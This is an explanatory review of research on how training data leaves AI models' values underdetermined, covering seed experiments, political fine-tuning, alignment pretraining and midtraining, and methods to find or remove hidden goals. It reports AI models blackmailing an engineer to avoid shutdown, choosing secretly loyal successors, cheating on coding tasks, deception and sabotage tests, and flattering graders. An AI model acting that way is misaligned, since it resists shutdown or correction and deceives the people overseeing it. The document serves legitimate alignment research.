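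Zhang and colleagues looked for a training run that fit bad data equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, which set the size of the training steps at each stage. Some schedules shrank the steps smoothly, while others repeatedly returned to larger steps, which might move a model from one low point on the loss surface to another.

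Models that fitted the bad advice more closely usually behaved worse on other questions, so the researchers searched for pairs of runs that broke this pattern, where one run had a lower training loss than the other but a higher alignment score. The Max Score Difference is the largest gap in alignment scores among these pairs, on a scale from 0 to 100. A large gap would suggest that the two runs had found different solutions.

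The gap in harmlessness scores was 16 to 17 points on the 24 standard questions. The table shows the gap on two other sets as the number of questions increased.

| Number of questions | Harmfulness benchmark | General user questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 200 | – | 4.1 |
| 320 | 2.1 | – |

Picking the largest gap from many noisy comparisons overstates the real difference, and asking more questions reduces the noise. Noise normally shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, which would have reduced the gap from 15.7 to about 4.3 at 320 questions. The gap fell to 2.1 instead, so it shows no sign of levelling off at a real difference.

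This is evidence that no better-behaved solution was easy to find, but the experiment compared different learning schedules, not different random seeds, and used only one model and one dataset. The Max Score Difference also excludes pairs that follow the usual pattern, so it would miss a run with unusually bad values if that run also had the lowest training loss.

### Cognitive biases

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compares how the seed, the fine-tuning data and the pretrained model influence 32 cognitive biases. One is anchoring, where a model suggests a larger allocation if the question first mentions a high figure such as 74%. Each bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no systematic bias. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own usual instruction data and each other's, with three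 seeds for every combination of model and data.

Bias scores varied between seeds slightly more than scores on a knowledge test did. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. But the overall pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. The researchers compared the two using the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each model's biases are to those of its own group than to those of the other group. The score is 1 for perfectly separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. In versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned, biases also depended more on the pretrained model.

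Even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped considerably. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and pretraining text, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. It used only one pretraining run of each model, so it is evidence that the biases depend on prior training, but not that they vary between pretraining seeds. Most of the biases are errors of reasoning, though a few, such as stereotyping and favouring one's own group, are closer to values.

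### Equal pretraining, unequal generalization

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, varied the pretraining seed on a much larger scale, pretraining 278 small language models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their data. The data described 5,175 cities through seven kinds of geometric statement, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities under code names. It never included the cities' coordinates, so each model had to build its own map from these statements.

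Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In the fine-tuning data, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The stress test mixed cities from both groups and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees. Always giving the most common angle would have scored 10%.

The 278 models had pretraining losses within 5% of each other, and the median model scored 89% on held-out questions of the kind it was trained on. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%, and 216 scored 20.5% or less, which Yang and Park count as a failure to generalize.

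Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would do well. Two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the best 15, about as many as expected by chance. To rule out small differences in loss as the cause of the variation in accuracy, Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each had reached the same loss. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%.

The fine-tuning seed had a much smaller effect than the pretraining seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models, which they had chosen to cover the whole range of scores, 14 times each. The strongest model always scored between 34% and 45% and the weakest between 5% and 10%, while one borderline model ranged from 9% to 31%. The pretraining seed explained 90% of the variation in scores among these seven models. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models with ten fine-tuning seeds each, it explained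 74%.

No particular set of initial weights or data order seemed to produce better results by itself. Yang and Park took ten of the runs and pretrained 90 more models, each combining the initial weights of one run with the data order of another. How well a run originally did had not predicted how well its initial weights or data order would do in a new combination.

### Copying one model's map into another

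Yang and Park suspected that the models differed in their internal maps of the cities. In a separate version of the experiment, they fed each city's true coordinates into the network throughout training, and accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 17%. The improvement therefore came from the correct map, not just from a distinct label for each city.

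They then copied the map of a strong model, the teacher, into a weak one. Let h₅(x; θ) be the activations that text x produces in the fifth of a model's six layers, where θ stands for the model's weights. The researchers continued the weak model's pretraining with an added penalty

L = |h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)|²

which is zero if the two models' activations match. They kept the penalty in place during fine-tuning. Two weak models that had scored 10% and 8% on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%.

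Yang and Park also trained the same weak models to imitate the strong model's predictions, but this did not have the same effect. The weak models then agreed with the strong model's top choice for the next token 83% to 84% of the time, up from 81%, but still scored only 7% on the mixed questions, so predicting more like the strong model did not make them respond to later training as it did.

The researchers also tried the method on Pythia language models, using public pretraining runs that differ only in their seed. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts about people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter model scored between 30% and 54%. In the 160-million-parameter model, copying a strong seed's activations into the weakest seed raised its score from 22% to 40%. Using the weakest seed's own activations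 as the target gave a score of 26%.

The main experiment is about geometry, though, where each question has a right answer. A model with a poor map gets angles wrong, whereas goal misgeneralization requires a model to competently pursue a different goal. The experiment shows that pretraining can leave differences that held-out tests miss and that affect what a model learns later. It doesn't show that the pretraining seed would determine which of two values a model learns when both fit the same data. Such differences may be smaller for values, since Liu and colleagues found that language models from two families represent values in similar ways, even though the models differ in much more than their seeds.

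### How many runs it takes to find a rare outcome

Fraser and colleagues point out that researchers usually run a fine-tuning experiment only once. Several of the studies described above used three to five seeds, which is still too few to find uncommon outcomes. If a share p of runs diverges from the rest, the chance that n independent runs include no divergent one is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and three runs, that is 0.95³, or about 86%. The last column of the table gives the highest divergence rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, if none of the runs diverged.

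| Runs | Chance of missing a 5% outcome | Chance of missing a 1-in-500 outcome | Highest plausible rate if none diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 99% | 63% |
| 5 | 77% | 99% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 26% |
| 30 | 21% | 94% | 10% |
| 59 | 5% | 89% | 5% |
| 1,500 | under 0.1% | 5% | 0.2% |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one odd maze agent among 512, which suggests a rate of roughly one in 500. At that rate, it would take about 1,500 training runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such agent. Common differences are much easier to find. If half of all runs produced one value and half another, three runs would include both 75% of the time.

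The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but fine-tuning runs that share a pretrained model are not. If a share ρ of the variation comes from pretraining, n fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs for estimating an average across pretraining seeds. In Yang and Park's random sample, this share was 74%, which would make ten fine-tuning runs equivalent to about 1.3 independent runs. The calculation also assumes that the test would detect a divergent model.

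An average over seeds can hide the risk, because developers usually release many copies of a single trained model. If 5% of training runs produced an unintended value, there would be a 5% chance that every copy had it.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would pretrain perhaps 60 models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tune each several times on data that fit two values equally well. For example, the honest answer could also be the kind one in every training conversation. The models should perform equally well on similar held-out conversations. The stress test would use situations where honesty and kindness conflict, such as a grieving user asking whether the poem they read at a funeral was any good. It would need several hundred questions, since the 16-point gap that Zhang and colleagues found with 24 questions may have been mostly noise.

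If training does not determine which value a model puts first, some models should consistently choose honesty and others kindness. If earlier learning determines the choice, nearly all models should choose the same value, and changing the pretraining text should be able to change which one. If there is no single value to learn, a model that puts honesty first in one context should often put kindness first in another.

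Van der Wal and colleagues have released pretraining runs that provide some of the materials for testing whether retraining changes a model's values. The runs were highly consistent apart from some outliers. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses ten of these runs to follow social biases through pretraining. But the largest of the models has only 410 million parameters, which may be too few for a model to have stable values.

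Larger models would be expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models, each of which took about 15,000 hours to train on an A100 graphics processor. At $2 an hour, 60 runs would cost about $1.8 million, and 1,500 would cost about $45 million. Researchers would also have to save the weights of any unusual model, because reusing its seed might not reproduce it. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, the new model's pattern of refusals differed from the original's almost as much as if they had changed the seed.

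Fine-tuning one large public model 60 times would take much less compute and would test whether fine-tuning alone can lead to different values. But it would miss differences that arise in pretraining, which were larger than those from fine-tuning for reward models, refusals and geometry.

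## Whether the same fine-tuning teaches different values to different starting models

Pretrained models differ in more than their random seeds. Developers also fine-tune models that were trained on different text or have already been fine-tuned in other ways. If earlier training determines what the later data leave unspecified, the same fine-tuning should give these models different values.

When models differ after the same fine-tuning, one of them may have kept a value it already had because the new data did little to remove it. Or the models may have learned different values from the same data. Researchers have much more evidence for the first explanation.

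### Opinions in known proportions

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, from a team led at Kyoto University, reports the most controlled experiment. The researchers took multiple-choice survey questions from the Pew Research Center and kept the 200 on which the most common Democratic and Republican answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They built smaller sets in the same way for education and religion. They trained the models on half of each set, with 25 rewordings of each question, then tested them on these "covered" questions in their original wording and on the uncovered half.

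Every corpus for a given pair of groups contained the same questions. Only the share of answers from each group changed, in eleven steps from 0% to 100%. The researchers trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. They used five training paths, all of which began with supervised fine-tuning. One path ended there, and the other four added direct preference optimization (DPO), GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or both in either order.

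To measure the result, the researchers counted how many of a model's answers matched each group's most common answer. If these counts are n₁ and n₂, the agreement score is

A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means the model sides with both groups equally often. Llama scored 0.72 on the covered questions after supervised fine-tuning on a corpus with 60% Democratic answers, and 0.26 when the corpus had 40%. Models exaggerated the imbalance in their corpus for all three pairs of groups, by an average of 13 to 17 points under supervised fine-tuning.

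Part of the exaggeration comes from the scoring, which counts only a model's most likely answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would score 1, not 0.6. The exaggeration shrank when the researchers used the full probabilities instead, and largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. On questions their corpus did not cover, the models leaned the same way as the corpus but less strongly, and the lean stopped growing once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

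The models may have learned something shallower than a political opinion. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the corpus usually reversed too, which suggests that the models had partly learned to prefer certain option numbers. Ordinary chat models have a similar weakness. About half the time, three of them gave a different answer when the options were reversed than they gave to other versions of the question.

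### Removing an old preference

To test how much the starting point matters, the researchers made eleven versions of Llama whose Democratic agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each version further on each of the eleven mixtures. This second round of supervised fine-tuning erased the old preference, however strong it had been. Every version reached an even score with a corpus between 40% and 60% Democratic.

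DPO on a balanced corpus left each version close to where it started, so the same data produced a Republican-leaning model from one starting point and a Democratic-leaning model from another.

The training objectives explain much of this difference. Suppose that a share p of the new examples favours the Democratic answer. Supervised fine-tuning reaches its lowest loss when the model gives that answer a probability of p, whatever it would have said before. DPO instead measures how far the model has moved from a frozen copy of itself, saved at the start of the stage. Its loss is lowest when

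new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β, which was 0.1 in these experiments, controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. If p is 0.5, the multiplier is 1 and the old odds survive unchanged, as prior odds do under Bayes' rule. The table applies the formula to two models that start out 1,000 to 1 in favour of one party's answer. It gives the probability of the Democratic answer at the lowest loss.

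| Democratic share of new data | Supervised, either start | DPO, Republican start | DPO, Democratic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 83% | over 99.9% |

Real training stops before it reaches these values, but the experiments followed the same pattern. DPO needed a larger opposing majority to cancel a stronger initial preference.

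Reinforcement learning could fail altogether. For each question, GRPO has the model generate eight answers and rewards those that match a target answer drawn from the mixture. The model learns from differences in reward among the eight. If it gives its most common answer 99.9% of the time, all eight will agree in more than 99% of cases, leaving almost nothing to learn from. DPO tends to leave models very confident, which may explain why adding GRPO after it worked badly. With GRPO after DPO, no mixture restored an even score for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the 11 Qwen versions and 8 of the 11 OLMo versions.

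The researchers also ran the five paths from the publicly released chat versions of the three models. Under supervised fine-tuning, the average agreement score differed from that of the base models by only 0.02, about as much as a new random seed might change it. The differences were larger after DPO or GRPO, especially when most of the corpus was Republican. The effect of a model's earlier training therefore depends on the new training method as well as the data. If one round of supervised fine-tuning gives the same result from two starting models, a developer cannot assume that reinforcement learning will too.

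### Similar answers, unequal stability

Two models can also reach similar scores by different routes and then react differently to further pressure. The researchers sorted 297 versions of Llama by their scores after the first and last stages of training. They called a model Republican-leaning if its agreement with Democrats was below 0.4, neutral from 0.4 to 0.6, and Democratic-leaning above 0.6. They tried five ways of disturbing each model and measured the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which a model switched from its preferred group's answer to the other group's. The table covers models that were Republican-leaning after two stages of training.

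| Intervention | Republican-leaning at first | Neutral at first | Democratic-leaning at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention that others give the opposing answer | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Order the model to give the opposing answer | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Push its internal activations towards the other group | 6% | 16% | 23% |
| Undo half of the last stage's changes to the weights | 0% | 11% | 48% |
| Fine-tune on 40 opposing answers to other questions | 20% | 36% | 35% |

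This is the study's closest parallel to underspecification. The agreement score corresponds to the ordinary test, and the interventions correspond to the stress tests. Forty further examples flipped 36% of answers in models that had started neutral, but only 20% in models that had leaned Republican all along. Unlike the hundred BERTs, which differed by chance, these models differ in a history that their developer knows. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't know that history and couldn't infer it from the score.

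The comparison has some weaknesses. Each group covers a range of scores, so the models that leaned Republican throughout may have had stronger preferences at the end. The 48% is also expected, because undoing half of the last stage moves a model back towards its earlier, opposite preference. And among models that ended up leaning Democratic, the 40 examples flipped 29% of answers in those that started neutral and 26% in those that leaned Democratic from the start, a very small difference. The evidence for the broader pattern is stronger. In Qwen, the 40 examples flipped 20% of answers when later training had preserved the first preference and 55% when later training had changed it. In OLMo, the figures were 26% and 64%.

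A model's history can even affect another model through data that never mention politics. The researchers had pairs of politically opposed Llama models answer questions about mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, then trained smaller student models on those answers. The students leaned slightly the same way as their teachers. On covered questions, the average gap between opposed teachers was 63 points, and the gap between their students was 2 to 6 points. Such small shifts would matter little on their own, but a developer who inspected the mathematics answers would have no reason to expect any.

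### Documents about how AIs behave

Models train on only a small number of survey answers, late in training. Some researchers have tried to change what models learn about AI systems much earlier, during pretraining or midtraining, a stage of training on documents that comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

For *Alignment Pretraining*, a team at Geodesic Research trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the material about AI. They removed most of that material for one model. For two others, they added synthetic articles, stories and lecture transcripts, about 1% of the text, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly.

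In each test question, the model chose between two actions, such as making its successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The researchers based the documents on 2,671 of these questions and held back another 1,503, drawn from textbooks, to see whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Questions behind the documents | Held-back questions |
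|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same fine-tuning, with 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 preference pairs. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen well-behaved AIs. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between these two models from 36 percentage points to 25, so they seem more likely to have kept some of their earlier tendencies than to have learned opposite lessons from the fine-tuning.

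The documents also worked when added late. Adding them only in the last 1% of the base model's training led to a final rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many were added throughout training. The similar results also make luck a less likely explanation for the low rates. Luck is a concern because the team could run each recipe only once, at about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and the pretraining seed alone greatly affected what the 278 small geometry models learned later.

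Another of the researchers' experiments came closer to testing whether models draw different lessons from the same data. In it, pretraining on documents about good conduct did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. So a model's earlier training can change how it answers questions about AI conduct without changing how it generalizes from narrow bad examples.

### Effects that faded

A larger model gave more discouraging results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the Geodesic documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning,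 but no safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

On the Geodesic questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three scored much higher than the Geodesic models had. That order did not hold on other tests. In conversations that tested for deception, sabotage and harmful advice, the two copies trained on documents mostly scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the copy without documents. The copy trained on documents about good conduct did better than the copy trained on documents about bad conduct on a blackmail test, but worse on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, for example on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three average scores did not differ significantly.

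OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make misconduct a more familiar topic, which could help the model learn good behaviour during later training. The Geodesic results are similarly odd, because after fine-tuning, the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AIs chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The documents may instead help models recognise an alignment test, in which case the higher scores would not reflect better values. In either case, the tone of what a model reads about AIs is a poor guide to how it will behave after fine-tuning.

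Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to teach concern for animals, a value that ordinary safety training hardly touches. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on about 2,500 documents that associate this concern with good outcomes, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then tested both copies on 26 animal welfare questions, repeated 30 times, and gave both the same unrelated fine-tuning.

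| Unrelated examples since | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The initial lead is weak evidence that documents are a better format, because the first copy learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from only 0.19 million. The loss of the lead is more informative, because 5,000 examples of later data made the two copies indistinguishable even though that data contained nothing against caring about animals. The gap closed partly because the second copy's score rose, so some of the later training may have improved how the models answered such questions, regardless of what they had learned about animals.

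Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results may differ from Geodesic's because they added their documents to a finished chat model, while Geodesic added its documents before any chat training. One reason to doubt this is that ordinary fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion scores in a separate experiment of theirs that started from a base model.

### Training on reasons

In 2025, Anthropic found that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in fine-tuning. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted as an agent with tools. They think the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories when fine-tuning gave little guidance. As evidence, they report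 that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant never took the unethical option. This only reduced the average rate of misconduct across three kinds of test from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas by instructing the model to consider its principles, and removed that instruction before training. In these responses, the assistant still declined the unethical option but usually explained why. Training on the best version of this dataset cut the rate to about 3%.

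An assistant that declines to blackmail someone may object to coercion, or it may just be working on another task. Its behavior is consistent with both explanations, which illustrates underdetermination. Many of the original responses simply ignored the chance to misbehave. Adding reasons to the responses rules out some explanations but not all, because a model could learn to give admirable reasons as just another part of a good answer.

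The results on less similar data reduce that worry but don't remove it. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, with no tools and no need to act. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, bringing misconduct down to about 1%. The content of the advice mattered, since the rate was 19% when they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for its models.

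Training directly on the test situation had also made the training look more successful than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the starting model. They trained it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, none of which targeted the blackmail test. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. To test whether such gains last, they trained three of four versions of a smaller Claude model on constitutional documents, then gave all four the same reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage through the end of reinforcement learning. The researchers do not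 know exactly why the documents work, or whether the stories need any particular content beyond a kind and ethical AI.

Documents may not be essential. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash first on documents about its traits and then on conversations that displayed them. The conversations effectively instilled the traits, including in situations unlike the training data.

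### Why the results differ

The tests' distance from the training documents explains part of the disagreement. The Geodesic team tested models on the kind of choice its documents described, and OpenAI's gaps shrank as the tests moved away from such choices. But Anthropic's stories and advice were also far from its tests, so distance cannot fully explain the disagreement.

The later training differed too. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which agrees with what the documents taught, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct mathematics and code. A value is more likely to survive later training that reinforces it than later training that ignores it. OpenAI's models also reasoned before they answered, and in the Kyoto experiments reasoning weakened the training corpus's effect on questions it didn't cover.

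The amount of text is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI suggests that its 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Geodesic's late additions contained only about 500 million and had a lasting effect. The content may matter more. Geodesic's documents were about AIs in general, while many of Anthropic's described one character in detail, including its reasons, and Anthropic later trained the model to play that character. If the persona account is right, Anthropic's approach should have a stronger effect. Researchers could test this by giving models trained on each set of documents the same later training, but nobody has yet done so.

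### Conflicts that the written rules leave open

Companies also write documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how they want their models to behave. These documents guide the people and models that produce the training feedback, so a gap in the text can leave a model's priorities unspecified before training begins.

*Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in use and generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one request, an internet provider asks whether to charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

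They sent the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). On more than 220,000 requests, at least two models differed meaningfully. On more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

Disagreement between models was a useful sign of problems in the specification. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five broke at least one of its rules 5 to 13 times as often on requests that had divided the twelve models. Some rules contradict each other. If a user asks for risky information that might have a legitimate research use, refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions, while answering may break a safety rule. The three models that judged the responses also interpreted the rules differently. Their agreement on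 what counted as a violation was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Gaps in the text are probably not the only cause of these differences. The twelve models came from four companies and differed in their pretraining, fine-tuning and intended character. Requests that divide models may also be harder to answer well under any set of rules. Because the list of values came from Claude's conversations and Claude models did most of the scoring, the test may detect some differences better than others.

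A specification can be incomplete without the training procedure being underspecified, and vice versa. If a company's rules tell a model to be fair and to serve the customer's business but never rank the two, they don't determine what to tell the internet provider. Ten retrained copies of the model might all recommend the lower price, but the rules would still not establish whether that advice was right. The rules could also rank honesty above kindness, but if every training conversation allowed the model to be both, training could still produce a model that puts kindness first. The company could fix the first problem by adding a sentence to the specification, but to fix the second it would have to train the model on cases where honesty and kindness conflict, or on the rule itself.

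## Whether hidden differences can be found or removed before use

If a company knew that its training data didn't show whether to put honesty or kindness first, training on cases where the two conflict would help. But usually nobody knows which values the data doesn't distinguish. An unintended value causes harm only if developers don't catch it before release, so the threat depends on how well they can check for it.

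### Choosing among models that score the same

Held-out tests cannot separate models that agree throughout the training distribution, so developers who want to choose between them need information from somewhere else.

Retraining with new seeds finds such models only by luck, so Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, forced their models to differ. They used the input gradient g, which measures how much each small change to a picture would change a network's output. They trained several networks together on the same data and added a penalty for each pair:

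cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂)² / (|g₁|² |g₂|²)

The penalty is 1 if both networks respond to the same change and 0 if their gradients are at right angles. In a picture with only two pixels, it would be 0 if one network responded only to the first pixel and the other only to the second, and 0.5 if the other instead responded equally to both. Used alone, the penalty produced networks that each relied on a few isolated pixels, so Teney and colleagues added a second penalty that kept the networks sensitive only to the kinds of change found in natural pictures.

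Researchers trained image classifiers on collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, every tile predicted the label perfectly. In each of four tests, only one tile still did, a different one each time. An ordinary network scored 99.8% when that tile was the handwritten digit and about 50%, no better than guessing, in the other three tests. When the researchers trained eight networks to differ from one another and took the best one for each test, the average was 84.8%. Training directly on data like the test data gave 85.5%.

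That result assumes that somebody picks the right model each time. A second experiment, on recognising tumours in tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals, showed that this is hard. The best of 12 models reached 82.5% accuracy on slides from the new hospitals, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. But accuracy on slides from the training hospitals was uncorrelated with accuracy elsewhere, and the best model for one group of new hospitals was usually not the best for another. A small labelled sample solved the problem, because accuracy on 1% of the slides from the new hospitals, fewer than 1,000 pictures, correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest.

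The missing information can therefore be small, but it has to come from the new situation. In CoinRun, it was one human choice between two candidate rewards. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a cautious agent that pursued the average of the two rewards without human input. It got the coin in 65.4% of levels, about halfway between the ordinary agent and the one trained on the reward a person picked. This hedging works when one course of action can satisfy both goals, as it often can when the coin lies on the way to the wall.

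Later work found such methods fragile. DivDis, introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), and a similar method, D-BAT, train models that agree on the training data but differ on unlabelled examples of a new kind. D-BAT makes the second model disagree with the first as much as possible. That works if the first model's shortcut gives the wrong answer on every unlabelled example. If the shortcut is right on half of them, a model that always disagrees with it is also right only half the time. DivDis makes the two models' answers statistically independent, which suits cases where the shortcut is right half the time but not cases where it is always wrong.

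Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data did not suit the method. Using the second-best network design or pretraining method lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two models did not help meaningfully, although two would not have been enough for Teney and colleagues' collages, which had four separate cues. Benoit and colleagues also proved that variety alone does not guarantee a useful model. For n yes-or-no test questions, there is a set of 2n − 1 models in which every pair disagrees on at least half the questions and no model does better than guessing.

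Choosing a model also remains difficult. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes replacing human labels with those of an algorithm that tried to identify which pictures contained a misleading cue. On one medical dataset, using the algorithm's labels to select a model worked about as well as picking one at random.

### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

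Developers could instead change the training so that it favours the intended goal. In the cheese game, a level separates the two goals if the cheese is away from the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes using an adversary, a program that chooses the training levels, to search for such levels without being given a description of the wrong goal.

The adversary uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels, while minimax regret training minimises the largest regret that any choice of levels could produce. If 1% of levels separate the goals, an agent that always reaches the corner fails only on those levels, while a clumsier agent that looks for the cheese fails 5% of the time on every level. Ordinary training would favour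 the first agent because it fails less often on average, but minimax regret training would favour the second because its regret is smaller on the levels that separate the goals.

| Agent | Average return | Largest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Goes to the cheese, fails 5% of the time | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Ordinary training favours the first agent, while minimax regret training favours the second. An adversary that looked only for low returns would be less useful, because it might choose mazes where walls block off the cheese. No agent can succeed in those mazes, so the regret is zero.

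In practice the method alternates between three steps:

1. Sample new levels from the training mixture, run the agent on them and estimate its regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store and update their regret, so that levels it has mastered drop out.

If the agent ignores the cheese, the store accumulates levels where the cheese is away from the corner, and the agent trains on them far more often than it would by chance. A more advanced version of the method also makes small random edits to stored levels, which produces many similar levels.

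The researchers tested the method on three grid games, with separating levels making up 0.001% to 10% of the mixture. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in the cheese game and in a game with keys and chests, and about 1% in a game where the cheese usually sat on a dish. In the cheese game, all the regret-based versions learned the right goal at 1%, and some did at lower shares. The version that edited levels and knew the best possible return on each learned the right goal in all three games at every share above zero.

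Knowing the best possible return on each level is a large advantage, and the researchers had to solve each level with a separate algorithm to get it. Without that knowledge, the method uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level instead. This failed badly with the keys and chests. The separating levels had ten keys but only three chests, and an agent that hoards keys rarely opens all three. If the most chests it has ever opened on a level is one, and it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. The adversary then does not choose the levels that would correct the agent. With this estimate, the version that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

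The method also failed when the mixture contained no separating levels, unless the edits could create some. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports a related technique for photographs, which likewise requires the training set to contain exceptions to the shortcut a classifier relies on. The classifier has to learn these exceptions one by one, so a slight change to the picture alters its answer on them more often. Giving more weight to the exceptions found this way raised accuracy on the hardest group of bird photographs from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

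### Broader data for values

Minimax regret training also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. A maze easily meets this assumption because the program has the cheese's exact location. When training a model's values, the reward usually comes from people or from a model trained on their judgements. If the graders prefer flattery to honesty in some rare situation, a model that flatters them there has zero regret under their scores, so the adversary would not select that situation for training.

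Nobody can list all the situations in which two sets of values would lead a model to act differently. One stress test of companies' model specifications began with 3,307 values, which form about 5.5 million pairs. Each pair could conflict in many contexts, and the experiments with news articles and school essays showed that a model may rank the same outcomes differently from one context to another. Broader training data would therefore have to teach the model a rule that it extends to conflicts it has never seen.

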